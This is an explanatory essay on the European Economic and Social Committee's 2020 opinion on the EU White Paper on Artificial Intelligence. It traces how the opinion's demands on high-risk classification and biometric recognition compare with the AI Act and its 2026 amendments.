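# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2020 opinion on the EU White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (INT/894)

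## The White Paper and the Committee that answered it

In July 2020 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, adopted an opinion on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence. The opinion (INT/894) responded to a White Paper that the European Commission had published that February. The Commission uses White Papers to set out policy options before it drafts a law. The Commission proposed a law on AI in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act.

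The Committee's two best-known demands concern high-risk AI and biometric recognition. The Commission wanted special rules for "high-risk" AI, and generally planned to count a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. The Committee thought this would leave dangerous uses outside the rules, and asked for a list of characteristics that make AI high-risk in any sector. It also asked for a ban on the widespread use of biometric recognition (AI that reads faces, voices, gait and other bodily signals) to watch people or to assess and categorise them, their behaviour or their emotions. Both demands are in the conclusions at the front of the EESC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a ten-page text with the same title as the paper it answers.

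### What the EESC is and what its opinions can do

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt them. The EESC advises all three institutions but has no vote in any of them.

The Committee's members come from organisations of employers, organisations of workers, and other bodies that represent civil society, as set out in Article 300 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016). The same article frees members from mandatory instructions, so a trade unionist on the Committee, at least formally, serves the general interest of the Union. In practice, the members sit in three groups: Employers, Workers, and Diversity Europe, which takes in everyone else.

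Under Article 304 of the same text (European Union, 2016), the institutions must consult the Committee where the treaties require it and may consult it whenever they see fit. Both kinds of request are called referrals. The Committee can also write on its own initiative, but 70% of the 160 to 190 opinions and reports it produces each year respond to referrals, according to the EESC's *Our work* page. INT/894 began as a referral from the Commission, which seems to have been optional because the White Paper was not a draft law.

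An institution that requests an opinion from the Committee can set a deadline of at least one month. If the deadline passes without an opinion, the institution can proceed without one. The treaty does not oblige anyone to follow the opinion.

Under its *Protocol on cooperation* with the EESC, the European Commission systematically explains why it has or has not taken up the Committee's suggestions. That wording dates from 2022 and replaced a protocol of 2012, but the Commission was already publishing its replies in batches in 2021, with one report covering the opinions of the September plenary session. The page for the EESC's opinion INT/894, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, also lists a Commission follow-up among its downloads.

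An answer does not show how much influence an opinion had, though, and nobody in Brussels seems to measure this. *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026), a European Court of Auditors report, covers the years 2019 to 2024, in which the EESC produced 1,015 opinions. It found that the Committee counted opinions and media mentions but did not consistently track how its recommendations fared in legislation. It also found that opinions sometimes arrive too late to matter. INT/894 reached the Commission nine months before the Commission proposed its law, when the main choices were presumably still open.

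### Who wrote it, and when

The rapporteur for INT/894, the member responsible for drafting the opinion, was Catelijne Muller. The EESC's July agenda listed Muller as a Dutch member of the Workers' Group (EESC, 2020). Muller had co-founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and had sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the panel that wrote the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines.

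Muller had chaired the Committee's study group on AI and written a text on the challenges of the technology in 2017. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* describes that text as a basis for the AI strategy that the Commission published in April 2018. The article also reports Muller's delight that her suggestions were used, which is a reason to treat the word "basis" with some care. This history matters for any later claim about influence because Muller's ideas had at least three routes into the Commission (the earlier EESC work, the expert group and INT/894). A passage in the AI Act that resembles the opinion could owe something to any of them, or to none.

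Muller wrote the opinion with a study group of 12 members drawn from all three of the Committee's groups, according to ALLAI's page *Catelijne Muller presents EESC opinion on EU Whitepaper on AI*. Under the Committee's normal procedure, a study group drafts an opinion, one of the specialised sections votes on the draft, and then the plenary, the full assembly, votes. The Committee calls its way of working "dynamic compromise", meaning that it seeks a consensus among all three groups.

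The Commission sent its referral on 9 March 2020. The Section for the Single Market, Production and Consumption adopted the draft on 25 June, and the plenary adopted it in mid-July by 207 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. About a third of the Committee's members, then a little over 300, did not vote. Business representatives helped draft the opinion and no employer voted against it, even though some of its demands sound like those of a trade union or a privacy campaigner.

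The sources differ by a day on when this happened, though the difference doesn't affect anything of substance. The Committee's typescript gives 15 July, both in its table of dates and above the president's name at the end. The press release, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 16 July, as does the Polish edition of the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, which published the EESC's *Opinia Europejskiego Komitetu Ekonomiczno-Społecznego „Biała księga w sprawie sztucznej inteligencji* (2020) on 28 October. The session ran over both days, and Muller presented the text on the 15th. A vote on the 16th would explain the discrepancy, and the Official Journal is the better authority for the date of a formal act.

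The Committee was one of many bodies that responded to the White Paper. The Commission had opened a public consultation alongside it, which drew over 1,200 replies to the questionnaires and some 700 written submissions, according to the EESC press release. The consultation closed on 14 June, before the Committee's section voted. Unlike the other respondents, the Committee had a role under the treaty, but many of them shared its more popular views.

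### What the Commission had proposed

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) aims to get Europeans to use more AI and to deal with the risks of some of its uses. The Commission called the first part an "ecosystem of excellence" and the second an "ecosystem of trust". The paper does not cover military AI.

The White Paper's proposals on excellence mostly concerned money and organisation. By the Commission's figures, Europe had invested some €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with around €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the following decade, and planned research and testing centres, university networks, help for small firms and a programme to get public services to buy AI systems.

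The White Paper proposed to build trust in AI through law. The Commission gave a commercial reason for this as well as a moral one. It argued that people who distrust AI will not use it, so rules that earn trust should speed up adoption. It also wanted to protect the single market, since a company selling across Europe might soon face a different regime in each country. Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban.

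Existing laws on data protection, equal treatment, consumer rights and product safety apply whether or not a machine makes the decision, but the Commission saw gaps. General product safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear how far it applied to software sold on its own. It dealt mainly with risks present when a product went on sale, which suits products that stay the same better than systems that change with each update or keep learning in use. Victims of discrimination will also struggle to prove it when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its decision.

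So the Commission concluded that a new law might be necessary, and that it should concentrate on high-risk AI to spare everyone else, small firms especially, the burden. Two conditions, both of them necessary, would normally decide what counted:

1. The sector is one where significant risks can be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security. The EU would review the list from time to time.
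2. The use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks. Here the Commission suggested looking at the effect on people: whether the system affects someone's legal rights or does something comparably serious, whether it could cause death, injury or significant damage, and whether those affected can reasonably avoid it.

The Commission illustrated the second condition with software that schedules hospital appointments. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a fault in this software will not normally do enough harm to justify new legislation, so the software stays outside the regime. This is a sensible example of the test excluding a harmless use in a risky sector. The Committee focused its criticism on the opposite case, a harmful use in a sector that was not on the list, for which the Commission gave no example.

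The Commission had seen part of the difficulty, because it made exceptions for uses that would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. One was AI for recruitment and in "situations impacting workers' rights", which on its face covers much more than hiring. The other was remote biometric identification, along with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". By remote biometric identification the Commission meant establishing the identities of several people at a distance, in a public space and on a continuous basis, by checking their faces or other biometric data against a database. An airport passport gate, which compares one traveller with one document, does what the Commission called authentication instead. The Commission added that certain uses affecting consumers might also be included.

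The White Paper classed an AI application as high-risk if it involved both a listed sector and a risky use, or if it fell under an exception. The Commission argued that this approach would provide legal certainty, because a firm in an unlisted sector could usually tell quickly that the new rules did not apply to it.

A system that did count as high-risk would have to meet requirements of six kinds.

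- **Training data:** the data should be broad enough for safe operation and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- **Records:** developers would document how they built and tested the system, and in some cases keep the data sets themselves.
- **Information:** whoever deploys the system should know what it can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.
- **Robustness and accuracy:** the system should cope with errors and resist attack, and its results should be reproducible.
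- **Human oversight:** the form could vary. Only a human might be allowed to refuse someone social security benefits, while a machine could refuse a credit card application so long as a person could review the decision afterwards.
- **Remote biometric identification:** this would have specific requirements of its own, and the Commission promised a broad public debate on which circumstances, "if any", could justify it in public places.

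To enforce these duties, the Commission relied first on a prior conformity assessment, a check that many products already undergo before they reach the EU market. Assessors might test or inspect a system, certify it, and examine its algorithms and the data used to develop it. A system that failed could go back for retraining. The Commission accepted that systems that learn in use might need repeated assessments, and national authorities would still monitor compliance afterwards. The duties would also bind companies from outside the EU that offered their products or services there.

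AI that was not high-risk would remain under existing law, and its makers could choose to apply for a quality label. The White Paper therefore had two tiers, whereas the German commission had wanted five. It had no tier for forbidden AI, so a company could go ahead even with a high-risk system once it had met the requirements.

### What the Committee welcomed

The EESC began its opinion by praising the Commission for promoting AI while insisting that the technology comply with European law and values. It also welcomed the White Paper's use of many recommendations from the EESC's own earlier opinions and from the High-Level Expert Group. Muller had worked on both, so the praise was partly for her own work. The EESC supported more investment, infrastructure and skills, help for small businesses, and the effort to bring together Europe's scattered AI researchers.

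On legal matters, the Committee particularly welcomed the White Paper's attention to fundamental rights, but wanted the Commission to look more closely at some of them, including fair trials, fair elections and the freedom to demonstrate. It approved of building on existing liability law, which decides who pays when something goes wrong. It agreed that AI needs conformity testing but doubted that a check before sale would be enough. It also criticised the White Paper's definition of AI and its thin treatment of work, and separately warned about coronavirus tracking apps.

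Most important for what came later, the Committee welcomed the risk-based approach. It did not ask for the same rules on all AI, and nothing in its opinion would bring the hospital's appointment software under the new law. It objected to the first of the Commission's two conditions, the list of sectors. It wanted the rules to cover dangerous uses in any sector while still exempting harmless ones.

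## Which uses of AI count as high-risk

### The gap in the sector test

The White Paper normally counted a use of AI as high-risk only if the use was risky and occurred in a listed sector. The Committee opposed the list because risky uses in sectors unlikely to be listed would escape the rules unless the Commission wrote an exception for them.

The argument is logically valid, but it depends on whether there are high-risk uses of AI outside high-risk sectors. The EESC pointed to targeted advertising, which it said can segregate, discriminate and divide, for example during elections. It also mentioned personalised pricing, where a seller uses what it knows about each customer to set their price. Four cases show how the test works with and without the sector criterion.

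| Use of AI | In a listed sector? | Risky use? | High-risk under the White Paper? | High-risk if only the use counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking hospital appointments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Diagnosing illness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeting political advertisements | No | Yes, according to the Committee | No | Yes |
| Screening job applicants | Usually not | Yes | Yes, by exception | Yes |

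The list of sectors doesn't improve the classification in any of these cases. Both hospital systems are in healthcare, so only their uses distinguish them. A supermarket chain that uses AI to sort CVs is in retail, which was not on the list, so the Commission had to make an exception to its own test to count the system as high-risk. It made no exception for political advertising, so its sector alone keeps that system from counting as high-risk.

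The Commission could have answered that it could update the list of sectors, and that the further exception it had suggested, for uses affecting consumers, might cover personalised pricing. The Committee knew about the exceptions and asked in its press release how many there should be. That is a fair question, because if the Commission must add an exception whenever someone finds a harmful use in an unlisted sector, it will end up with a list of uses anyway.

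The opinion also warned that the gap would offer a "window" for companies to get round the rules deliberately, but it gave no example of how a company would do this. The main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because people targeted by a discriminatory system are unprotected whether or not its maker was looking for a loophole.

### Why the Facebook example needs something more

The press release used a different, weaker example. It described advertising as a low-risk sector and said that Facebook's news aggregation "can be regarded as a low-risk use". Muller then argued that fake news and deepfakes spread on Facebook had influenced how people voted.

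If Facebook's news feed really is a low-risk use, removing the sector list would not make it high-risk, because it would still fail the remaining condition that the use itself be high-risk. The opinion avoids this problem by calling election advertising "a high-risk use or effect", but the press release sent to journalists does not.

To cover the news feed, the law would need a different definition of harm. The White Paper focused mostly on a system's effects on particular people. One false story in one feed does very little to any single reader, so the harm, if there is any, is to the election.

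The opinion's proposal to add society and the environment to the kinds of harm that make a use risky would help here. But the opinion spent only one sentence on it and left it out of the conclusions at the front, so the Committee's best-publicised example relies on a proposal it hardly argued for. The proposal is also difficult to put into law, and the opinion set no threshold for either kind of harm. A hospital can count misdiagnoses, but it is much less clear how a company would measure its effect on an electorate, or separate the effect of its AI from that of the users who wrote and shared the posts.

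### Characteristics instead of sectors

The Committee wanted a list of "common characteristics" in place of sectors, but did not draft one. The cases above of the rejected job applicant and the misdiagnosed patient suggest that the list might include whether people stand to lose something important and whether they can easily refuse the system or undo its result.

The opinion doesn't choose between two ways of using such a list of characteristics. The law could contain the characteristics themselves, and every company would have to decide whether its system had them. This would leave few gaps but a lot of uncertainty. Alternatively, lawmakers could use the characteristics to choose particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and put only those uses in the law. A company could then check whether its use was listed, but the high-risk rules wouldn't cover any use the lawmakers had missed.

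The White Paper's point about legal certainty applies most strongly to a law that identifies high-risk uses by the characteristics alone. Deciding whether people are "vulnerable" or an outcome is "reversible" takes judgement, and small firms would have to pay someone to make those decisions. Some would presumably comply unnecessarily, and others would drop the product.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff paper that accompanied the draft AI Act, gives the results of the Commission's public consultation. Overall, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, and 30.6% doubted that this was right. Small and medium-sized firms supported the limit by 51% to 21%, and a clear majority of large firms also supported it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it, and several warned against creating loopholes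 for applications classed as low-risk.

These figures come from a question about whether to limit the rules to high-risk AI, on which the Committee agreed with business. They show support for narrow rules, but they don't measure support for the sector test, because rules can be narrow without being tied to sectors. Respondents also chose to take part, so the percentages can't be taken to represent European opinion.

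### The Commission drops the sectors

The Commission dropped the sector test when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It explained in a footnote that broad sectors are "not really helpful" for identifying high-risk uses. It said that some applications in high-risk sectors are low-risk, such as software that manages documents in the courts, and that applications in sectors classed as low-risk can be high-risk. The Committee had made the latter argument in its 2020 opinion.

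The European Parliament's report on AI had taken the opposite approach and kept the strict sector test, under which a use was high-risk only if it fell within a listed sector and was itself risky. The exhaustive list of sectors covered employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, the public sector, defence and security, and finance, banking and insurance. Parliament also listed electoral processes and political campaigns among its high-risk uses, but a party's campaign doesn't obviously belong to any of those sectors, so the test, read strictly, would not have classed it as high-risk.

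The Commission replaced the sectors with two routes into the high-risk category. One is for AI that serves as a safety component of a product, where existing law already requires an outside body to check that product. The other is for everything else, and uses ten criteria to pick out particular uses:

1. how widely people use the system, or soon will;
2. whether it has already caused harm or serious concern;
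3. how severe the harm would be;
4. whether it could affect many people, or whole groups;
5. whether it could cause more than one of these harms;
6. how far people depend on the result, and whether they can opt out;
7. whether they are in a vulnerable position in relation to whoever uses the system;
8. how far the outcome can be reversed;
9. whether effective legal remedies are available;
10. how far existing EU law already prevents or reduces the risk.

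This closely resembles a list of common characteristics. Commission staff applied it to 132 uses from a draft technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and to others from Parliament's report and the consultation. They admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the results rested partly on judgement.

However, the Commission used the criteria only to make the list. It considered writing general criteria into the law and leaving each provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name) to assess its own risk. It accepted that this might catch dangerous uses its own list had missed, since a fixed list of uses could have gaps just as a fixed list of sectors could. But it rejected the idea because companies would face too much uncertainty and cost in working out whether the rules applied to them.

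It also left out the Committee's main example. Commission staff reasoned that two other proposals, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and a regulation on electronic privacy, would cover elections and political campaigns. They also cited the Digital Services Act as a reason not to ban the exploitative micro-targeting of voters and consumers. This reasoning follows the tenth criterion, except that neither proposal was law yet. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, but the privacy regulation never passed.

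The Commission also did not add society and the environment. Its ten criteria concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The fourth gives weight to harm that affects whole groups, which partly addresses the Committee's point about society, but none covers damage to the environment.

### Whether the opinion changed the Commission's mind

The Commission knew what the Committee had recommended, since it wrote the follow-up that the EESC lists beside the opinion. Its proposal, which left out sectors, came after the opinion, so the opinion could have influenced it.

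There is little further evidence that the opinion influenced the Commission. In the footnote where it rejects broad sectors, the Commission credits no critic. It names the White Paper and Parliament as supporters of the idea, then gives the opposite view as its own. Others had also made the Committee's complaint. The consultation had closed a month before the plenary vote, so the Commission already had the warnings about loopholes. It published its final report on the replies on 17 July 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EC White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, had asked for a more nuanced classification of risk in June.

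The Commission could also have decided to drop the sector test by itself. It had needed exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification from the start, and once its staff were screening uses one at a time, the test added little. The opinion may well have reinforced a conclusion that several people were reaching. The best reason to think that outside criticism mattered at all is that the Commission abandoned the test while Parliament, which had a vote on the law, still supported it, but this doesn't show whose criticism mattered.

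### The list that became law

The AI Act of 2024 kept both routes. Under Article 6, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. AI is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which groups specific uses under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

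The AI Act classifies the hospital examples much as the Committee would have wanted. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk because it is regulated as a medical device, while the appointment system is not high-risk. Annex III lists systems that decide which emergency patients are treated first, so software that ranks patients can be high-risk if the order matters enough. It also lists recruitment systems.

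The Commission's draft had no entry for elections, and Parliament voted to add one in 2023. The final Annex III covers AI intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign's logistics. A system built to target political messages at voters can therefore be high-risk, whatever sector its maker is in. On this example, Parliament's addition brought the law into line with the Committee's position.

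The election entry in Annex III covers only systems intended to influence elections. It doesn't cover Facebook's news feed, which is designed to keep people reading, even if the feed does swing an election. Parliament also voted in 2023 to list the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law left them out. The Digital Services Act deals with them instead, by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. Annex III also leaves out most personalised pricing. It covers the use of AI to set prices for life and health insurance, but not for products such as shoes or flights.

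Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III describes it. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and must be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. Software that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. The provider must document its judgement and register the system. This departs from the Commission's position in 2021, when it refused to let providers decide whether they fell under the rules.

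Article 7 comes closest to the Committee's remedy. It allows the Commission to add uses to Annex III without a new law, based on criteria derived from the ten in the impact assessment. A new use must carry at least as much risk as those already listed and fall within one of the eight existing areas. This second condition brings back a little of the sector test, because areas such as "employment" and "law enforcement" are broader than the uses listed under them, and a harmful use outside all eight cannot be added unless Parliament and the Council amend the Act. Personalised pricing in ordinary shops is probably one such use. The Act requires the Commission to consider by August 2028 whether new areas are needed.

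Article 7 still concerns risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under one of its criteria, the Commission must weigh a system's benefits for "society at large", but the article does not include the criterion on harm to society that the Committee asked for in 2020.

### The 2026 amendments

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) to simplify how the rules take effect. Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force in late July.

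Its largest effect is to delay the requirements for high-risk AI. Those for uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that national authorities and technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. In December 2026, more than six years after the opinion, no company yet has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

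The amendments did not change the uses listed in Annex III, including the entry on elections. They changed which AI in products counts as high-risk. The European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" so that a feature meant only for convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function. A component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery will fall mainly under machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

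Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws in this way. In a negotiating paper that April, the Council of the EU (2026) reported no support among governments for such a radical change, which would have largely exempted medical devices, toys and lifts from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. AI that diagnoses patients would have been largely exempt too, although it counts as high-risk under both the White Paper's test and the original Act.

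The final text keeps the Article 6(3) exemption but reduces the paperwork. The Commission had proposed to end the registration of exempted systems. Registration remains, but providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons for claiming the exemption in the EU database. They must still document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission also published draft guidelines on how to classify systems at about the time the amendments were finished. The original Act required the guidelines by February 2026.

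The new dates also extend an older exemption to more systems. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their makers later change the design significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private employer can keep using a recruitment tool that was on sale before December 2027, and its maker can keep selling new copies, as long as the design does not change significantly.

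## Biometric recognition and the power to refuse a technology

### Human-in-command

The Committee also criticised the White Paper more broadly for asking how to regulate AI but not whether Europe should accept every kind of it. It called the paper's tone slightly "fatalistic", as if people had no choice but to accept AI. It urged the Commission to always keep open the option of refusing a given type or use of AI altogether, which the Committee calls the "human-in-command" approach.

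The name goes back to an opinion on AI and society that the EESC adopted on its own initiative on 31 May 2017, also with Muller as rapporteur. In the EESC press release, Muller argued that people should be in charge of "if, when and how AI is used" in everyday life. She meant this to go beyond technical control, saying it was up to people to decide whether they wanted AI to provide care or make medical decisions, and whether to accept AI that might threaten their privacy or autonomy.

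The White Paper already required human oversight of high-risk AI, meaning that a person can check or overrule a system once it is running. A school could fully meet that requirement by appointing someone to supervise software that reads pupils' emotions. Human-in-command also covers the earlier decision of whether schools should have such software.

Muller has also used the phrase more narrowly. Agence Europe reported her view that a machine may take a decision only if a human can explain the reasons for it, and is in that sense "in command". This narrower meaning gives nobody grounds to refuse a machine whose decisions can be explained, and the 2020 opinion relies on the wider one.

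The charge of fatalism is mostly fair, since the White Paper had no category of forbidden AI. It is less fair on remote biometric identification, because the Commission had promised a public debate that could have ended in a ban. The Committee welcomed the debate and came close to asking for a ban.

### What counts as biometric recognition

Four different technologies can start from the same face or voice:

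- Verification, which the White Paper called authentication, unlocks a phone for its owner.
- Remote identification picks out wanted suspects among the people in a station.
- Categorisation sorts people into groups. The German regulator gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos in order to choose advertisements, on the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page.
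- Emotion recognition infers feelings or intentions, as when call-centre software listens for anger in a voice.

The Committee's term "biometric recognition" covered much more than the White Paper's exception for remote identification and other intrusive surveillance. It included systems that analyse tiny facial movements, gait, tone of voice, heart rate and temperature, most of which do not need to identify the person. Companies were already using such systems to assess people's behaviour and mental state, including in recruitment.

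The EESC proposed allowing biometric recognition only if it has a scientifically proven effect and is used in a controlled environment under strict conditions. Widespread use "for surveillance or to track, assess or categorise humans or human behaviour or emotions" would be illegal. The Committee wanted no emotion detection at all in workplaces.

The Committee did not define "widespread", which could refer to the number of people scanned, cameras installed or organisations using the technology. One camera in a busy station may scan more people in a day than a hundred cameras in small offices.

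"Controlled environment" is just as open to interpretation, and it matters more because it applies to every use. Presumably a hospital ward is controlled and a public square isn't. If so, police who used cameras in a square to look for one abducted child would break the rule, even though one search isn't widespread use. The rule might also forbid people to unlock their phones with biometrics in the street, which the Committee surely didn't intend.

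A "proven effect" could mean that the system measures what its maker says it measures, or that using it does some good. Face recognition can meet only the first standard if it recognises people correctly but does not help the police catch anyone they would otherwise have missed.

### Whether machines can read emotions

The Committee claimed, without citing a study, that no sound scientific evidence shows that anyone can accurately read a person's inner emotions or mental state from their face, gait, heart rate, voice or temperature, let alone predict their future behaviour.

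In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on how faces express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions of the same emotion vary substantially across cultures, situations and people in the same situation, and similar facial movements can express different emotions.

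The Committee was about right on faces, if "accurately" is read strictly. A scowl is some evidence of anger, but it is a poor reason to mark down an employee, who may be concentrating or need glasses. However, the review covered only faces, and the Committee applied its claim to gait, temperature and everything else without further support. Similar doubt is reasonable there, since a heart can speed up from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, but the review doesn't provide evidence for it.

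Better AI will not necessarily solve this. Developers often train emotion recognition systems on pictures that people have labelled as "angry" or "sad", so a system that reproduces those labels perfectly has only learned to match the labellers' guesses. A system that combined several signals from one person over months could do better than one that uses a single photograph. The Committee's rule leaves room for such progress, because its first part depends on proof of an effect.

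This argument does not apply to remote identification, where the system outputs a name that someone can check, so the case against that technology needs a different basis.

### The gap in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data, which it defines as data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. The Committee pointed out that many systems assess behaviour or emotions without identifying anyone, so they might fall outside the definition. An example of such a system is a shop-window screen that estimates whether passers-by look bored and keeps no pictures.

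The word "might" is needed here because a clear picture of a face usually allows someone to identify the person, whether or not the shop tries to. Data about an identifiable person also falls under the GDPR's ordinary rules, even when it doesn't meet the regulation's definition of biometric data. The gap is real but narrower than it first looks, and lawmakers could close it by changing a definition, so it supports new rules more than a ban.

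### The chilling effect, and the case for police use

Finally, the Committee argued that people who feel constantly watched change their behaviour to fit a norm. It called this "chilling effect" an invasion of privacy and noted that the European Court of Human Rights does too. It also said science had proved the effect, again without citing a study. The Committee warned that biometric recognition could affect freedom of assembly as well. For example, someone who expects the police to scan every face at a demonstration may stay at home.

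The argument that monitoring changes people's behaviour gets stronger as the technology improves, unlike the argument that the science is weak. People who are nervous about joining a demonstration have more reason to stay away if the cameras never make a mistake. The argument also applies to emotion recognition that doesn't work, because employees who know that software is scoring their smiles will still smile for it.

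The effect depends on what people believe about the cameras, though, and a legislature can change those beliefs without a total ban. If police could turn on live identification only for a few hours, with a judge's permission, to find a kidnapped child, most people would have little reason to avoid a protest the following week. This is the best case for allowing some police use. There is also a case for some medical uses, such as software that helps doctors recognise distress in patients who can't describe it. The Committee's rule would probably allow the medical software, if trials showed that it worked, but forbid the police search.

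Errors weaken the case for large-scale police use of biometric recognition. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on a wanted list. If the system spots nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people, it will produce about 100 false alarms and nine correct ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts will point to the wrong person. Officers can check each alert before acting, but they will still scrutinise, and may stop, many innocent people. A search for one person in one place during one afternoon produces far fewer false alarms.

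### The Committee's second attempt

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed forbidden practices, but its biometric ban covered only certain live identification by police in public. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the draft did not ban biometric categorisation, face databases or emotion recognition.

Parliament and the Council then asked the Committee for its view of the proposal. Muller was rapporteur again, and on 22 September 2021 the plenary adopted the new opinion, INT/940, by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. In the EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German text of that opinion, the members objected that the draft would leave shops, stadiums and employers free to use biometric identification, and everyone free to use most emotion recognition. They called for bans on:

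- automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other biometric features, in public and private spaces, except to authenticate people in specific cases such as entry to a secure area;
- automated recognition of behavioural signals in the same spaces;
- systems that use biometric data to group people by ethnicity, gender, political views, sexual orientation or other grounds on which EU law forbids discrimination;
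- AI that infers emotions, behaviour, intentions or traits, except in very specific cases such as some health uses.

This is better drafted than the 2020 rule. It names the uses it would permit, so it does not depend on how "widespread" and "controlled" are interpreted, and it would allow people to unlock their phones with biometrics.

The Committee also took human-in-command to mean that the law should reserve certain decisions for people, in fields such as justice, policing, healthcare, housing, credit, employment and education. The English summary, the EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, calls these decisions "the prerogative of humans". The final Act goes only a little way towards reserving decisions for people across all those fields. For example, police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because a live identification system produced a match.

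The Committee described its biometric demands as largely in line with a joint call made three months earlier by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators. Those two bodies wanted a general ban on recognising people in public spaces, and the Committee wanted the ban to cover private spaces too. In 2023, more than 100 civil society groups and advocates asked for bans on biometric surveillance in a letter covered in Biometric Update's *Civil society groups want broader restrictions on biometrics use in AI Act*. *Prohibited AI Practices* credits campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important part in protecting fundamental rights in the Act.

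Parliament took up much of this. On 14 June 2023 it voted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces, emotion recognition in key sectors and biometric categorisation, according to EUbusiness' *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023). The national governments, however, wanted a narrower ban that would exclude border areas and let police use live identification for any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*.

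### What the AI Act bans

The result was a compromise. Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains four bans on biometric AI.

| Banned practice | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions | Medical or safety reasons |
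| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data sets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live remote identification by police in publicly accessible spaces | Strictly necessary searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats, and suspects in listed crimes |

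The exceptions for live identification cover a wide range of cases but set strict procedures. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect. For suspects, the crime must be one of 16 listed kinds and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes terrorism, murder, drug trafficking and environmental crime.

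Each use must target a specific person and needs permission in advance from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If permission is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the national regulators. Such use is allowed only in countries that have passed a law permitting it, so a government that wants a complete ban can have one by not passing such a law.

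These safeguards answer a good part of the worry about chilling effects, which the European Union accepted in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. It says that live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. But the ban stops well short of what the Committee wanted:

- It doesn't cover searches of recorded footage after a significant delay.
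- It applies only to law enforcement, which leaves shops and stadiums to data protection law. National privacy regulators have already prohibited some such uses under the GDPR.
- Prisons and border controls do not count as publicly accessible spaces, and the Act does not apply to national security at all.
- It forbids the use of these systems but not their sale, whereas the other three bans cover both.
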